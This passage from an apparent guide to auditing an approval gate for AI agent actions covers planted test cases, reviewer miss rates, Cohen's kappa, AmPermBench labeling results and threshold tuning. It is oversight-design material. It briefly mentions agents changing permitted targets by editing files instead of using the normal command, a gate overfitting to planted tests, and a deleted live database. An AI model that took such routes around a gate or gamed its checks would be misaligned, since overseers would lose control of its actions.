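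Planted cases are seriously limited because people can only plant dangers they have thought of. Random samples of real actions are less efficient but can turn up something nobody expected, so a company needs both. Developers should change the planted cases regularly and keep them out of the gate's training data, or the gate may get better at the test without getting better at catching dangerous actions.

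Planted cases can also be used to estimate how many harmful actions the reviewer of the samples misses. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 allowed actions and finds three harmful ones, but recognizes only 12 of 20 planted cases. The reviewer's detection rate is about 60%, so the sample probably contained about five harmful actions.

### Whether reviewers agree

An estimate of the miss rate also depends on what reviewers count as harmful. The usual check is for two people to label the same actions without consulting each other. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

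κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each label ten of 1,000 actions harmful, but only four actions are labeled harmful by both. They agree on 98.8% of all actions, but they would agree on 98.0% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.39. Of the 16 actions that at least one reviewer labels harmful, they agree on a quarter.

If all those labels are correct, the overlap also gives an estimate of how many harmful actions both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, a detection rate of 40%. If the second reviewer's own ten finds are 40% of all the harmful actions, there were about 25, and both reviewers missed about nine. This estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers are likely to miss a well-hidden action.

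In AmPermBench, the AI model's labels agreed closely with those of the person who checked them, with a kappa of 0.82. Three of the six disagreements were about edits with no clear target. In the other three, the agent had changed a permitted target by editing a file instead of using the normal command, and the two labelers differed on whether the method mattered. Someone has to settle that question in a written policy, because more practice wouldn't settle it. The reviewers can then relabel those cases.

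### When to move the threshold

A company should find out why the gate missed an action before changing a threshold, because checking more actions won't help if the gate checked that one and wrongly allowed it.

When losses are small and frequent, the rule for a single request gives a break-even error rate. Suppose a company lets refunds between $40 and $50 run without approval. If a review costs $2 and catches half of the mistakes, reviewing a $45 refund is worthwhile when more than about 9% are wrong. If 12 of 1,000 sampled refunds are wrong, the estimated error rate is between about 0.7% and 2.1%, so the company can keep its threshold. If 120 are wrong, the range is about 10% to 14%, and the company should require approval for these refunds too.

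Evidence for raising the threshold comes from refunds just above it. If reviewers reject 2% of refunds between $50 and $60 and catch half of the wrong ones, about 4% are probably wrong. That is below the break-even point of about 7% for refunds of this size, so the company could stop requiring approval for them. It should keep sampling them afterward, because people may start to ask for $59 refunds.

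When the harm is severe, one incident, such as a deleted live database, is enough reason to gate that kind of action at once, without waiting for a reliable estimate of its rate. A clean sample of 300 is far too small to justify removing the gate, since it can't rule out a rate of one in 200.

The company should choose the sample size and the result that would trigger a change before it looks at the data. If it runs a test every month with a 5% chance of a false signal, it has a 46% chance of at least one false signal within a year. If it reacts to each one, it will keep moving the threshold for no reason, and users will no longer know what to expect.

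Earlier results can also become outdated. A new model, tool or group of users can change both what the agent attempts and how well the gate judges it. After such a change, the company should rerun the planted cases and temporarily sample more of the allowed actions before relying on the earlier miss rate.
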